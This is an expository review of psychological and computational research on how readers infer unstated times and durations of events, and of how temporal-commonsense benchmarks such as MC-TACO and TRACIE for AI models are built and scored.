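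By the same habit, a reader might settle on nine o'clock for Callum's departure and forget that eight or eleven were also possible. But Khemlani and colleagues were writing about order and events in general and didn't test this. Their account also covers the difference between an event as a moment and as a stretch of time. "It exploded when he arrived" makes the arrival a moment, while "It exploded while he arrived" makes it last long enough for the explosion to happen during it.

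### Guessing the total from the time so far

None of these experimenters asked readers for numerical estimates. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) did in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, but they didn't give people a story to read. They told students how long something had been going on and asked how long it would last in total. In one question, a cake had been in the oven for a certain number of minutes, and in another, a friend had been watching a film for a certain time when a visitor arrived.

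The best guess depends on two things, how long such events usually last and how long this one has lasted already. If *T* is the total duration and *t* the time so far, Bayes' rule, which also gave the estimate of Callum's departure, becomes

P(*T* given *t*) = P(*T*) × P(*t* given *T*) ÷ P(*t*)

P(*T*) is the duration prior. For P(*t* given *T*), Griffiths and Tenenbaum assumed that the visitor was equally likely to look in at any moment of the event. The chance of looking in at minute *t* of a cake's baking is then 1 ÷ *T* if *T* is at least *t*, and zero otherwise, because a cake that takes 30 minutes can't have been baking for 35.

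Suppose that 40% of cakes take 30 minutes to bake, 30% take 45 minutes, and 30% take an hour. Someone learns that a cake has been in the oven for 20 minutes. Multiplying each share by 1 ÷ *T*, where *T* is the total baking time, and scaling the results to add up to 100% gives the fourth column.

| Total baking time | Share of cakes | Share × 1 ÷ *T* | If 20 minutes have passed | If 35 minutes have passed |
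|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 40% | 0.0133 | 53% | 0% |
| 45 minutes | 30% | 0.0067 | 27% | 57% |
| 60 minutes | 30% | 0.0050 | 20% | 43% |

Griffiths and Tenenbaum used the median as their single guess, which is the duration that the event is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. After 20 minutes, the median total baking time here is 30 minutes. After 35 minutes, the cakes with the shortest baking times are ruled out and the median rises to 45 minutes.

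How quickly the guess rises depends on the shape of the prior. Most films last about two hours, so if a visitor learns that one has been running for 30 minutes, the best guess for its length is still about two hours. The guess begins to rise only when the time so far gets close to that figure. When a few events last far longer than the rest, the best guess is a fixed multiple of the time so far. For example, if the probability of a total *T* falls in proportion to 1 ÷ *T*², the median is about 1.4 times the time so far.

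Griffiths and Tenenbaum built their priors from records, such as the running times of films and the baking times in recipes. The medians from the formula were close to the students' median answers for films, cakes and human life spans. The match for cakes is the most striking, since baking times cluster around certain values and no simple curve describes them.

The students did worst on the reigns of Egyptian pharaohs, guessing that they lasted longer than the records suggest. A separate group of students also overestimated how long a pharaoh usually reigned. When the researchers put that higher figure into the formula, its predictions matched the first group's answers well, so those students had apparently reasoned sensibly from a wrong prior. The researchers also asked about marriages but left those answers out because so many people predicted that the marriage would last forever.

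The close match is for the typical answer of a large group, and one person's guess could be far off. In a reply, Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008) showed by simulation that the group's medians would look much the same if each person remembered only a few examples, such as the baking times of two or three cakes. The group's answers can therefore reflect the spread of baking times even if no individual knows it.

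A reader faces the same problem when a story breaks off partway through an event. If a telephone rings when a character has been writing a letter for half an hour, the formula estimates how much longer the letter would have taken. But the students answered a direct question and could think for as long as they wanted.

### Whether readers infer times without being asked

Two groups of psychologists disagreed in the 1990s about how much readers infer without being asked to. Graesser, Singer and Trabasso (1994), in *Constructing Inferences During Narrative Text Comprehension*, argued that readers are always looking for explanations. As they read, they work out why events happened, what characters ultimately want and how they feel. McKoon and Ratcliff (1992), in *Inference During Reading*, argued that readers infer much less unless they have a special purpose. In their view, readers automatically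 make only the inferences needed to connect nearby sentences and those based on information that comes to mind quickly and easily.

In a story from McKoon and Ratcliff's earlier work, an actress falls from the fourteenth storey. It seems obvious that she dies, but memory tests suggested that readers had inferred little more than that something bad had happened. Graesser and colleagues would not have expected readers to firmly infer her death either, because they thought that readers mostly explain what has happened and seldom predict what will follow. The two groups disagree more about whether readers infer a character's larger goals, which are often not needed to connect one sentence to the next.

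Neither side said much about durations. Graesser and colleagues listed thirteen kinds of inference, but how long an event lasts is not a separate kind. On their view, readers should work out a duration when it helps to explain something, such as why a traveller is exhausted. On McKoon and Ratcliff's view, it would depend on whether the next sentence makes sense without the duration and whether the duration comes easily to mind.

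Anderson's results fit both views. A reader who reaches "seven hours later" has to work out where everyone is now to follow the next sentence, and most people know roughly how long a film lasts. Her students also knew they would be asked about the characters, which may have made them keep track more carefully than usual.

The baking result is harder to interpret. Readers can understand the story without considering how long cookies take to bake, and the baking time explains nothing that happens later. If readers inferred it anyway, they inferred more than coherence required. McKoon and Ratcliff could reply that everybody knows baking takes longer than putting cookies on a plate, so the information came easily. That is reasonable, but nearly any result would fit if experimenters decided afterwards which information had come easily. They would need to measure this beforehand, much as Anderson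 did when she counted how many people thought of a judge.

In *Construction or updating?*, Brich, Papenmeier and colleagues (2024) found that people infer missing action when an event continues after a gap, but seem not to when a new event begins. Eighty German students, one of whom was later excluded, looked through short sequences from wordless picture books about a boy, a dog and a frog. Sometimes a blank replaced a picture that linked two parts of the action. If the same action then continued, students spent longer on the next picture, presumably working out what they had missed. If a new event began, they spent longer on its first picture whether or not a blank came before it.

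This fits the idea that people fill gaps when they need to connect one thing with the next. In the event-indexing model, readers update only what has changed, whereas in event segmentation theory they start afresh at the end of each event. The students seemed to do both, filling in a continuing event and starting again at a new one. But the researchers made the new events by splicing in pictures from a different sequence, so there was often nothing sensible to infer about the gap, unlike in a story that jumps from a wedding to a christening.

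Together with the baking result, this makes it likely that readers have a rough sense of whether an event takes minutes or hours, and that they use it to judge whether a scene is still going on. Inferring a departure time requires much more precision. In Anderson's passages, readers needed to know only that a film was over, and in the experiments by Kelter and colleagues, they needed only to distinguish a short activity from a longer one. None of these studies tested whether someone who learns that Callum reached Leeds at six has already inferred that he left in the morning before reading the next sentence. An experimenter could test this by having Callum remember, a few lines later, either the sunrise or the sunset as he left Inverness, and checking whether readers slowed down at the sunset.

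## How far people agree when asked for times

Reading times are only indirect evidence of when readers think events happened, but researchers can also ask them directly. In an annotation study, several people, called *annotators*, usually mark up the same text independently. They follow written instructions, for example to note how long each event lasted or which of two events came first. If they broadly agree, their answers can be used to test a program. Otherwise, a program may lose marks for an answer that a sensible reader would give.

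### Upper and lower bounds

When a newspaper reports that George W. Bush met Vladimir Putin in Moscow, readers can infer that the meeting took more than ten seconds and less than a year, and most people could narrow that down a good deal. Pan, Mulkar-Mehta and Hobbs (2011), in *Annotating and Learning Event Durations in Text*, had three annotators estimate the durations of nearly 2,300 events in 58 news articles. For each event, the annotators gave a lower and an upper bound that together covered about 80% of the likely cases. The bounds for a rainstorm, for example, should leave out extremes such as ten seconds or forty days. The annotators also had to answer as the article's first readers would have, so if an article from autumn 1990 discussed a coming war with Iraq, they had to ignore how long the war really lasted.

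Two people's ranges will hardly ever be identical, so Pan and colleagues measured how far they overlapped. They turned each range into a bell curve with its peak in the middle and a tenth of its area beyond each bound. They used a logarithmic scale, on which equal steps stand for equal ratios, because 20 extra seconds matter far more to an event that lasts one second than to one that lasts a year. The middle of a range from 10 to 30 minutes is therefore about 17 minutes, not 20. Two annotators' agreement is the area their curves share. If one says 10 to 30 minutes and the other says 10 minutes to 2 hours, they score 0.51 out of 1.

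How often the annotators agreed depends on how much overlap one requires.

| Overlap that counts as agreement | By chance | Without guidelines | With guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or more | 36% | 72% | 80% |
| 0.5 or more | 12% | 31% | 45% |
| 0.9 or more | 1% | 7% | 4% |

"By chance" describes an annotator who knows how long events in the news tend to last but hasn't read the article.

The guidelines helped because many of the largest disagreements came from unclear questions. If three people "were injured" in an attack, one annotator may time the injuring, which took seconds, and another may time the injuries, which took weeks to heal. If a country wants a guarantee that it "would not be attacked", one annotator may time an attack, which may last minutes, and another may time the peace, which could last for years. Pan and colleagues wrote rules for such cases, and agreement rose.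 But the annotators used the rules on a different set of articles, so the change of articles may explain some of the gain.

People agreed much better on coarser questions. Pan and colleagues took the middle of each range and recorded whether it came to seconds, minutes, hours, days, weeks, months or years. Two annotators' middles fell in the same unit only 44.4% of the time, but agreement rose to 79.8% when neighbouring units also counted as a match. Requiring the same unit is harsh near the border between two units. A range of 30 minutes to an hour has its middle at 42 minutes, and a range of 35 minutes to two hours has its middle at 65 minutes. The first counts as minutes and the second as hours, although their curves overlap by more than half.

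They put chance agreement on this looser test at about 15%, which looks too low. Two people picking at random from seven units would choose the same or neighbouring units in 19 of the 49 possible combinations, or 39% of the time. The 80% agreement is still about twice that.

The annotators did best on whether an event lasted more or less than a day, and agreed 87.7% of the time. Researchers often correct such figures for lucky matches with a statistic called *kappa*:

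kappa = (agreement − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

Here chance agreement is 52.8%, so kappa is 0.349 ÷ 0.472, or 0.74, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The question suits the news unusually well because few of the events lasted about a day. Most lasted either a few minutes or between a week and six months. Stories about meals, journeys and weekends may contain more borderline cases.

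Pan and colleagues also trained a program to answer the same question, and it was right 76.6% of the time. Always answering "more than a day" would have been right 59% of the time, and people agreed with one another 87.7% of the time. The program's score was therefore more than halfway from the first figure to the second.

### What untrained people say about durations

Three annotators who have studied guidelines are not typical readers. In *Fine-Grained Temporal Relation Extraction*, Vashishtha, Van Durme and White (2019) asked similar questions of 765 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker saw two neighbouring sentences from the web with two events highlighted, and chose one of eleven durations for each event, from "instantaneous" through "minutes" and "years" to "forever".

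Two workers chose the same duration 24.6% of the time and were one step apart 25.3% of the time. On average they were 2.24 steps apart, slightly more than the gap between minutes and days. Pan's annotators agreed far more, but they had fewer units to choose from, the whole article to read and rules for awkward cases. The two studies don't show which of these differences mattered most.

Even experts disagree about how long events last. In *Decomposing and Recomposing Event Structure*, Gantt, Glass and White each marked the same 100 sentences. They agreed well on whether an event had a natural endpoint but only moderately on its duration. When they felt surer of their answers, they agreed more on endpoints but not reliably more on durations.

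### Starts and ends

Vashishtha's workers also placed each pair of events on a shared timeline by moving sliders, and they agreed more closely on this task. The rank correlation between two workers' placings averaged 0.665, where 1 would mean they had put all the starts and ends in the same order. This fits a general pattern in which people find it easier to say which event came first than how long an event lasted. But the order of two events depends on both their starts and their ends, and people find one of these much harder to judge than the other.

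Earlier researchers had asked annotators to choose among some version of Allen's interval relations, and even experts often reached a kappa of only about 0.6. In *A Multi-Axis Annotation Scheme for Event Temporal Relations*, Ning, Wu and Roth (2018) split this choice into two simpler questions, which event started first and which ended first. In a trial, the researchers gave paid online workers one question or the other and checked their answers against those of experts.

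| | Which started first? | Which ended first? |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who passed the entry test | 50% | 11% |
| Of those, workers who kept up the standard | 74% | 56% |
| Correct answers | 67% | 37% |
| Time per answer | 33 seconds | 52 seconds |

The last two rows leave out workers who failed the entry test, which required seven correct answers out of ten. The remaining workers still got only 37% of the questions about ends right. Random guessing among the four possible answers (before, after, at the same time, or impossible to tell) would get about 25% right.

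Ning and colleagues suggested two reasons. Writers leave out durations they expect readers to know, such as the four years of an American college degree. Readers also find lasting events harder to process, as Coll-Florit and Gennari's experiments had suggested.

Uncertainty about an event's duration also makes it harder to agree on when the event ended. In Pan's collection, the most common duration range ran from about 3.5 times shorter than its middle value to 3.5 times longer. If a meeting began at two o'clock and the middle value is an hour, a range like that puts the end anywhere between 2:17 and 5:30, so two annotators who agree on the start can be hours apart on the end.

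Ning and colleagues dropped end times from their dataset, MATRES. Two experts who compared only start times agreed with a kappa of 0.84 on about 400 pairs of events. Paid workers then marked 36 news articles, for about $400 in total, and matched the experts on 88% of the check questions.

Besides leaving out the ends of events, Ning and colleagues stopped asking about pairs that had no sensible order. In one article, Serbian police tried to restore order, and clashes killed 51 people. The police may never have restored order, so annotators can't say whether they did so before or after the deaths. MATRES places intentions, opinions and hypothetical events on separate timelines, and annotators compare events only within a timeline. Workers judged that 28% of the events did not belong on the main timeline. The 0.84 therefore measures agreement only on events that both experts had already placed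 there, and readers asked to order every event in an article would agree less.

Asking only when events started recovered a good deal of information. Earlier annotators had compared whole intervals in the same 36 articles, and had called 800 of the event pairs that both groups marked too vague to order. The MATRES workers gave a definite answer for 608 of these. In one of them, it became clear that controllers couldn't contact a plane, and someone said a prayer. It is hard to say when "becoming clear" ended, but it began before the prayer.

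An event's end can be easier to time than its start. In the story of Callum's drive to Leeds, the writer gives the arrival time, so readers who are unsure how long the drive took are also unsure when he left. Ning and colleagues' results don't rule this out, because they are averages for events in the news, which may include few cases like his.

### Whether the event finished

An annotator marking when an event ended also has to decide whether it reached its end. By the linguists' rule, "was driving around" implies "drove around", but "was driving to Leeds" leaves open whether the driver got there. In *Human Temporal Inferences Go Beyond Aspectual Class*, Pruś, Steedman and Lopez (2024) tested whether ordinary speakers follow this rule. They asked 108 native English speakers, for example, whether "I studied history" must be true if "I was studying history" is true. Each person saw about half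 of the 50 phrases and answered on a slider from "no" to "yes".

For phrases without a natural endpoint, nearly everybody said yes, as the rule predicts. The one exception was "enjoy your company", perhaps because someone can say "I was enjoying your company until you insulted me" and mean that the evening was spoiled.

For phrases with an endpoint, the rule predicts that people will answer no. They clearly did so for only four of the 30 phrases: writing a novel, finding a parking spot, reaching the summit and returning home. Answers leaned towards yes for fourteen and were divided for the other twelve. Most people said that someone who was eating a strawberry ate it. People who start eating a strawberry nearly always finish it, but many who start writing a novel do not. One participant described estimating how likely the person was "to complete the action".

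Pruś and colleagues concluded that people answer by thinking of ways the action might stop short. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the answers and the participants' comments. They didn't separately ask how often people leave strawberries or novels unfinished, which would have tested the explanation properly. The question also contained the word "necessarily", and many participants seem to have answered about what was probable instead. Readers of stories have good reason to do the same, since a writer who mentions that a character was eating a strawberry will seldom add that the character finished it.

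The researchers then put the questions to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model now several generations old, and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. The results matched neither the linguists' rule nor the participants' judgments. The model's answers were mixed for only three phrases, far fewer than had divided people. It gave a high probability to yes for "return home" and "reach the summit", where most people had said no. Pruś and colleagues wondered whether people learn about interruptions from physical experience that text can't supply, but they acknowledge that a single old model is weak evidence for that.

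### Do readers work these times out at all?

A more basic objection is that annotators may be inventing answers to questions no reader would ask. In *NarrativeTime*, Rogers, Smelkov and Rumshisky (2019) argued that comparing events two at a time goes against the way people read. A story with 50 events has 1,225 pairs, and no reader considers them one by one.

Their annotators build a single timeline for the whole text instead. They highlight events in the order in which they happened, and the software gives each one the next number. An event that belongs between 1 and 2 can take the number 1.5. The annotators also label each event by how much the text tells them about its limits:

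- A *bounded* event starts after the event before it on the timeline and ends before the next one. Nadia's arrival at her brother's flat is bounded.
- An *unbounded* event overlaps some point on the timeline, but its start and end are unknown. Tom's unpacking was under way when Nadia arrived, and the story doesn't say when he began or finished.
- A *partially bounded* event has one known limit. If Mary calls for John and he stops working, the end of his work is known but the start isn't.

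An annotator can thus record that Tom was unpacking at six without guessing the rest. Ning and colleagues had favoured the starts of events, but Rogers and her co-authors saw no reason to. In an account of a resuscitation, for instance, readers care most about how it ends.

Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues say in *Dense Temporal Annotation on a Timeline*, a later version of the work, that texts leave much temporal information open and that readers don't normally infer it, "nor do they make the same inferences if pressed to do so". Two of the researchers marked up the same 36 articles as MATRES, and their timelines fixed more than 100,000 relations between events and times. Their agreement on these relations had a kappa of 0.68, compared with 0.58 in the 2019 pilot, which used about 3,500 words of fiction. Both figures are well below the 0.84 for MATRES, but these annotators had a harder job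 because they had to relate every event to every other and keep the whole timeline consistent.

Their reasons for differing are more informative than the totals. The researchers went through six of the articles and sorted the differences by cause.

| Cause of the difference | Share |
|---|---|
| One annotator put events in order, the other treated them as roughly simultaneous | 30% |
| They placed the event at different points | 22% |
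| One marked an action, the other the state it led to | 20% |
| One gave the event limits, the other left it open | 12% |
| They chose a wider or narrower span for an open event | 8% |
| Mistakes | 8% |

The largest group hardly counts as disagreement about time. If firefighters ordered an evacuation, one annotator may place the order before the evacuation and the other may treat them as simultaneous, but both would understand the timing in much the same way. The confusion between an action and its result is the one Pan's guidelines addressed with the example of the injured people. Only the 22% are clear cases of two careful readers disagreeing about when something happened. The researchers judged their own differences, however, and may have been generous in deciding that both readings were reasonable.

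One of their own observations also counts against the first half of the claim. In an example from the guidelines, John comes back to Boston, buys a cinema ticket, has a coffee and goes to see a film, having already read the book. The text doesn't say whether he read it before he came to Boston. But reading a book takes longer than getting to a cinema, so he had probably finished it before he bought the ticket. The researchers told annotators to ignore such reasoning and link the reading to the point where the text mentions it, but the annotators couldn't do so consistently and still inferred times from durations.

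Readers don't seem to work out every time relation in a text, and two readers will probably differ if made to try. But this claim is too strong for simpler questions. People mostly agree on which of two events started first, and on whether something took minutes or months. Kelter and colleagues' baking experiment suggests that readers notice such large differences in duration without being asked. Rogers and colleagues did not test ordinary readers for this.

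### Recording the doubt

Hospital records raise the same problem with higher stakes, but unlike events in fiction, a patient's cough began on an actual day, even if nobody wrote it down. Leeuwenberg (2019), in *From Text to Time*, a doctoral thesis at KU Leuven, and Leeuwenberg and Moens (2020), in *Towards extracting absolute event timelines from english clinical reports*, worked on placing the events in such records on a calendar. Annotators give the most likely time for each event's start and end, and the earliest and latest plausible times. The approach is close to Pan's, but the bounds apply to dates as well as durations.

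Suppose a patient who enters hospital on 10 March has been coughing "for a few weeks". An annotator might put the start at 17 February, no earlier than 3 February and no later than 24 February. This range extends fourteen days before the best estimate but only seven days after it. Leeuwenberg represents this with a *two-piece normal distribution*, which joins halves of two bell curves with different widths at their peak. The area of each half is proportional to its width. If both bounds represent the same degree of uncertainty, the chance that the cough began before 17 February is 14 ÷ 21, or two thirds.

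A doctor could then get the probability that the patient was already coughing on a given date, instead of a falsely precise start date for the cough. Leeuwenberg measured agreement by how much two annotators' curves overlapped, whether one annotator's time fell within the other's bounds, and whether both put events in the same order. Two annotators who choose different days can still agree by these measures.

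### Questions with a stable answer

"When did he leave Inverness?" is a poor test question about Callum's drive, because sensible readers will say anything from eight to eleven. "Did he leave before he reached Leeds?" has a certain answer but doesn't test knowledge of durations. "Did he leave before noon?" is better, because answering it requires knowing roughly how long the drive takes, but not whether it takes seven hours or ten. Most of the agreement in these studies is on questions like the last one, about which event started first or roughly how long something took. People disagree too often about exact durations and unstated end times for those questions to have a single correct answer.

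The evidence comes mostly from news articles, and the fiction pilot suggests that stories are harder to annotate. Rogers and colleagues cite flashbacks, indirect speech and long descriptions as difficulties. Annotators will therefore probably disagree more about stories than they did in MATRES, even if they are asked only when events start.

Test-writers can also keep every annotator's answers instead of settling on one, as Rogers and colleagues did when they published both annotators' complete sets of timelines. They scored one annotator's answers on six articles against the other's, as they would a program's, and the result was 73%. A program that scored 90% against either annotator would probably have learned that person's habits as well as the timing of events.

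## Why the inference became a test for AI, and how the tests are built

Wenzel lists ten datasets for testing temporal commonsense, nine of which were published between 2019 and 2023. Programs had recently become much better at answering questions when the answer was in the passage. Questions about unstated times tested how well they could answer without that help.

### The case for testing it

The researchers who built these datasets justify them in much the same way. Their argument makes four claims:

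1. The text doesn't contain the answer, so a program can't find it by looking for the right words.
2. People supply the answer easily.
3. Supplying it takes knowledge of the world combined with reasoning about the particular story.
4. Programs need the resulting timeline for practical work.

Some questions in these datasets fail the first condition because the passage contains the answer. Wenzel raises this doubt about a collection of roughly a million questions that researchers made by rewording older datasets. Given the sentence "We waited until 2:25 PM and then left", a program can tell that the waiting began before the leaving just by understanding "then". Stricter rules can prevent this. MC-TACO's question writers could not use any question that a word or phrase from the passage would answer, and two other people checked their work.

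A program's training text may also contain the answer, such as how long the drive from Leeds to Aberdeen takes. People learn such facts from outside the story too, and this is the knowledge that researchers want to measure. Prior exposure is a problem only if the training text includes the test's own answers, which is a risk with any published test.

The claim that people answer easily is harder to defend. Vashishtha and colleagues' online workers often disagreed about how long events lasted, and Ning and colleagues' workers gave wrong answers to most questions about when events ended. Test-writers discard the questions people disagree on. That is reasonable, because the argument needs only some questions that nearly all readers answer alike. But a high human score then covers only the remaining questions, so it is weak evidence of how easily people infer unstated times in general.

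Some questions also probably don't need both knowledge and reasoning. A program that knows supper usually happens in the evening can answer many questions about supper without following the story. One way to check is to change a detail of the passage so that the right answer changes. Wenzel describes an MC-TACO example in which a woman meets a former lover, Tom Ransome, who is now an alcoholic. The question is how often Tom drinks, and "every other night" is a likely answer. Gardner and colleagues rewrote the passage so that Tom "keeps very healthy habits", which makes that answer unlikely. On a set of questions altered like this, the share for which a model got every answer right fell from 38% to 14%, while people still did well. Questions can therefore be written to require attention to the story, but the original ones evidently let a program do fairly well without much of it.

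The last claim is that the inference is useful for other tasks. Zhou, Richardson and colleagues argue that without a timeline of a story's events, programs can't reliably answer questions about time, work out what caused what, or help people with scheduling. *Improving Event Duration Prediction* (2020) similarly presents knowledge of durations as useful for building story timelines and answering questions about time. There is a little evidence for this. Wenzel cites a program that put shuffled sentences back in order using commonsense knowledge, such as that someone calls 911 before the police arrive. It got the best results of its time on several datasets. Zhou, Richardson and colleagues didn't test any of the three uses they named. The only other dataset they tried was MATRES, which is also about the order of events.

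*Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (2023) studies how programs can predict how long a fact stays true, so that outdated facts can be discarded. It found that doing well on this task didn't necessarily go with doing well at judging how long events last. Common sense mostly separates events of very different lengths, such as seconds and years. It can't settle whether something lasts one year or two, and many of the facts in the paper's questions changed within one to ten years.

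Readers of stories seldom need such precision, as a defender of the tests could point out. It hardly matters whether Nadia's drive took six hours or seven. The same is true of many questions about causes, but scheduling depends on the difference between a half-hour meeting and an hour-long one. A good scheduling assistant therefore needs to be able to tell minutes from months, but that ability may not be enough.

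### MC-TACO

MC-TACO (2019) was the first dataset to cover all five kinds of temporal commonsense. Zhou, Khashabi and colleagues built it in four steps:

1. Online workers read a sentence from an existing collection of reading passages. They wrote a question about one of the five kinds and gave a correct answer.
2. Two more workers checked each question. If everyone agreed that it was sound, each checker added one right answer and one wrong one.
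3. A program produced further answers from these, for instance by changing "once a week" to "twice a month". The researchers also had BERT, an early language model, suggest replacement words.
4. Four workers marked every answer as likely, unlikely or invalid. The researchers kept an answer only if all four called it likely or all four called it unlikely.

This left 1,893 questions and 13,225 question-answer pairs, or about seven answers per question. The researchers had aimed for 20 candidate answers per question in the third step, so the workers probably rejected or disagreed about many of them.

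One example passage quotes Gerald Ratner, a company chairman, on the benefits of a deal, and the question is how long he spoke. Thirty minutes and one hour are likely, while nine hours and twenty seconds are unlikely. A program receives the passage, the question and one answer at a time, and labels that answer likely or unlikely. BERT could identify that a speech takes minutes or hours, but it could not distinguish one hour from nine.

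Zhou, Khashabi and colleagues scored programs in two ways. *Exact match* is the share of questions on which a program judges every answer correctly. *F1* gives partial credit. It combines *precision*, the share of the answers the program called likely that really are, with *recall*, the share of the likely answers that it found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a program accepts thirty minutes, one hour and nine hours as possible lengths for Ratner's speech. Its precision is two thirds and its recall is 1, so its F1 for this question is 0.8. Its exact match is zero, because nine hours is wrong. Wenzel prefers exact match, the stricter measure, because a program that accepts "1.5 months" and rejects "6 weeks" is probably matching words rather than estimating the duration.

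| | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Calling every answer likely | 49.8% | 12.1% |
| Calling every answer unlikely | 17.4% | 17.4% |
| BERT | 66.1% | 39.6% |
| BERT, with durations converted to convenient units | 69.9% | 42.7% |
| One expert, on 100 of the questions | 87.1% | 75.8% |

The paper puts the gap between people and the best program at about 20%, but it is 17 points on F1 and 33 on exact match. The figures in the table compare the expert's score on 100 questions with the program's score on the whole test. On those 100 questions, the program scored slightly higher than it did on the whole test, with 72% on F1 and 45% on exact match.

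The first two rows of the table also show a weakness in the test. In nearly a third of the questions, a program never has to separate likely answers from unlikely ones. Calling every answer unlikely gets 17.4% of the questions entirely right, because those questions have no likely answer. In another 12.1%, every answer is likely.

The expert scored only 75.8% on this test of common knowledge. Zhou, Khashabi and colleagues explain that commonsense is what most people agree on, so any one person will sometimes differ. The strict scoring also magnifies small differences. Someone who judges 96% of single answers correctly, with mistakes scattered at random, will get all seven answers right on only about 75% of questions. The expert therefore probably agreed with the workers on nearly every answer. But the human score comes from one person, and another expert might have scored several points higher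 or lower.

Two later datasets test narrower tasks. *Improving Event Duration Question Answering by Leveraging Existing Temporal Information Extraction Data* (Virgo, Cheng and Kurohashi, 2022) turned the durations that Vashishtha and colleagues had collected into DurationQA, a set of 7,082 questions such as how long it takes a worker to clean three windows. A program wrote the questions and answers. Because people often disagree between neighbouring units of time, every wrong answer is at least two units from the right one. If the right answer is in hours, for example, no wrong answer is in minutes or days. The researchers gave no human score. *TIMEDIAL* (Qin, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) uses everyday conversations. Each of its 1,104 test items hides a time expression and offers two right and two wrong replacements. Where they could, the linguists who wrote the wrong ones reused a time or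 number from the conversation, to catch programs that merely match words. For example, if a meeting begins at three o'clock and the speaker still has time to get there, it may now be a quarter to two but not half past three. A program got credit only if it ranked both right answers above both wrong ones. People did this 97.8% of the time and the best model 74.8%. One model based on BERT was misled by 52% of the wrong answers that repeated a phrase from the conversation.

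### TRACIE

Neither of these datasets is about stories, and most of their questions concern things the text mentions. Zhou, Richardson and colleagues built TRACIE to test implicit events. They drew its stories at random from ROCStories, a collection of very short stories that online workers wrote about everyday incidents.

For each story, one worker wrote five phrases describing events that the story doesn't mention but that a reader could infer. For each phrase, the worker also reworded two events from the story, one close to the start of the implicit event and one close to its end. A program then picked more events from the story at random to bring the total to 20 comparisons per story. Four workers judged each comparison. The researchers kept the majority's answer and dropped comparisons on which the workers couldn't agree. Two of the researchers also checked phrases with vague verbs such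 as "have" and corrected 5% of the answers about when events ended.

Every item consists of a story and a statement that an implicit event starts or ends before or after an explicit event. The program has to decide whether the statement is true. The researchers made false statements by swapping "before" and "after" in true ones.

In TRACIE, "X ends before Y" means that X ends before Y begins, not before Y ends. The researchers compared both the start and the end of X with the start of Y, the explicit event, because annotators find starts more obvious. Ning and colleagues had found much the same with news articles. Together, the questions about X's start and end sort Allen's thirteen interval relations into three groups.

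| Implicit event X compared with the start of explicit event Y | Interval relations in the group |
|---|---|
| X starts before and ends before | X before Y, X meets Y |
| X starts before and ends after | X overlaps Y, contains it, starts it, is started by it, is finished by it, or equals it |
| X starts after and ends after | X during Y, X finishes Y, X is overlapped by Y, is met by it, or comes after it |

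A fourth combination is impossible, since an event can't begin after a moment and end before it. If two events begin together, the researchers count the cause as first, so hitting someone starts before that person gets hit. The rule is sensible and rarely needed, but it makes a few items more about causes than time.

In one of the published items, a family watches an episode of the cartoon *SpongeBob* that is especially funny for the adults. The implicit event is that the adults laughed at the jokes. The statement is that the laughing ends before the family watches the show. A reader can work out the answer in a few steps:

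- The adults laughed at jokes in the episode, so they had to be watching it already.
- The laughing therefore started after the watching started.
- It must also have ended after the watching started, because it couldn't end before it began.

The statement is false. The steps use knowledge about jokes and some logic, but no knowledge of how long anything lasts.

Other items do depend on duration. In a story about a road accident, a character named Farrah is distracted and looks away. Zhou, Richardson and colleagues explain that her distraction probably ended before a later event began, because a distraction is usually shorter than the time between its start and the start of the later event. If she became distracted ten seconds before the later event, a three-second distraction would have ended by then, but a one-minute distraction would not. The reader has to estimate both the gap and the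 length of the distraction.

TRACIE has about 5,400 items. Most datasets put the larger part into training, but Zhou, Richardson and colleagues used only 20% for training and kept 80% for testing. They reasoned that nobody could write enough examples to cover all the commonsense knowledge the task needs, so a program would have to get it from elsewhere. The small training set only shows the program what the questions are like, and the large test set gives a steadier score. Zhou, Khashabi and colleagues had split MC-TACO 30% to 70% for the same reason. The 20/80 split makes TRACIE a test of what a program already knows, though a program that has misunderstood "ends before" could still fail for lack of practice with the format.

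### How sound is TRACIE?

The answers seem reliable. The researchers tried 100 randomly chosen items and reached 94% agreement. After they discussed their differences, their answers matched the dataset's 98% of the time. They had designed the test and knew exactly what its odd wording meant, so ordinary readers might do somewhat worse. But the result is better than the earlier trouble with end times would suggest. Offering only two choices, comparing ends with starts, and discarding disputed items presumably all helped.

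The uneven balance of answers is a bigger problem. A program that ignored the stories and always gave the most common answer for each type of statement would be right 64.1% of the time, including 69.8% of the time on statements about when events end. The implicit event X usually ends after the explicit event Y begins, partly because two of the three combinations the format allows have this order. A program trained on similarly unbalanced data would learn to favor the common answers. Zhou, Richardson and colleagues therefore also made a balanced version of the training set by randomly removing items of the more common types.

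A score of 64% on TRACIE may reflect real knowledge if the program never saw the usual pattern of answers, but it may reflect none if the program learned that pattern or happened to favor it.

### Answering with the story hidden

Researchers can also check a dataset like this with a *partial-input test*, which hides part of each question to see how well a program can guess the answer without it. In true-or-false tests about a passage, they often hide the passage. If a program still scores well, the people who wrote the statements have usually left clues in them by accident, such as words that appear more often in false statements.

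Zhou, Richardson and colleagues hid the stories in TRACIE and didn't expect programs to fall to 50%. Many of the statements can be judged on their own. Nobody needs to read a story to know that a boy starts avoiding foods he can't eat with braces before the braces come off, or that people don't finish laughing at a show before they watch it. After examining items, the researchers estimated that 65% of them were answerable in this way. A person would have to guess the rest and would get half of them right, so the best expected score without the stories is

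0.65 + (0.35 × 0.5) = 0.825, or 82.5%

The researchers regard the hidden-story version as partly a legitimate test of commonsense. Knowing when people with braces change what they eat is temporal commonsense, and a program that knows it deserves some credit. But the claim that TRACIE measures reasoning about stories is weaker as a result, because about two thirds of the items can be answered from general knowledge and only the other third require a program to build a timeline from the story.

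A model's score with the story hidden also reflects both useful knowledge and accidental clues in the wording, and the two need to be separated. Some evidence suggests that accidental clues are few. A standard language model trained on the balanced items scored 52.6% without the stories, close to guessing. If the wording had given the answers away, that model should have been able to learn to use it. The researchers' best model, which had extra training on time, scored 75.3% without the stories and 78.9% with them, so reading the stories added less than four points.

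Qin and colleagues ran a similar check on conversations. Their best model scored 66.7% when given only the speaker's turn containing the blank, and about 75% when given the whole conversation. Picking two of the four options at random would be right one time in six. A single turn is often enough to rule out wrong answers, such as a ten-second walk to work, but the model's training on similar conversations must have helped too.

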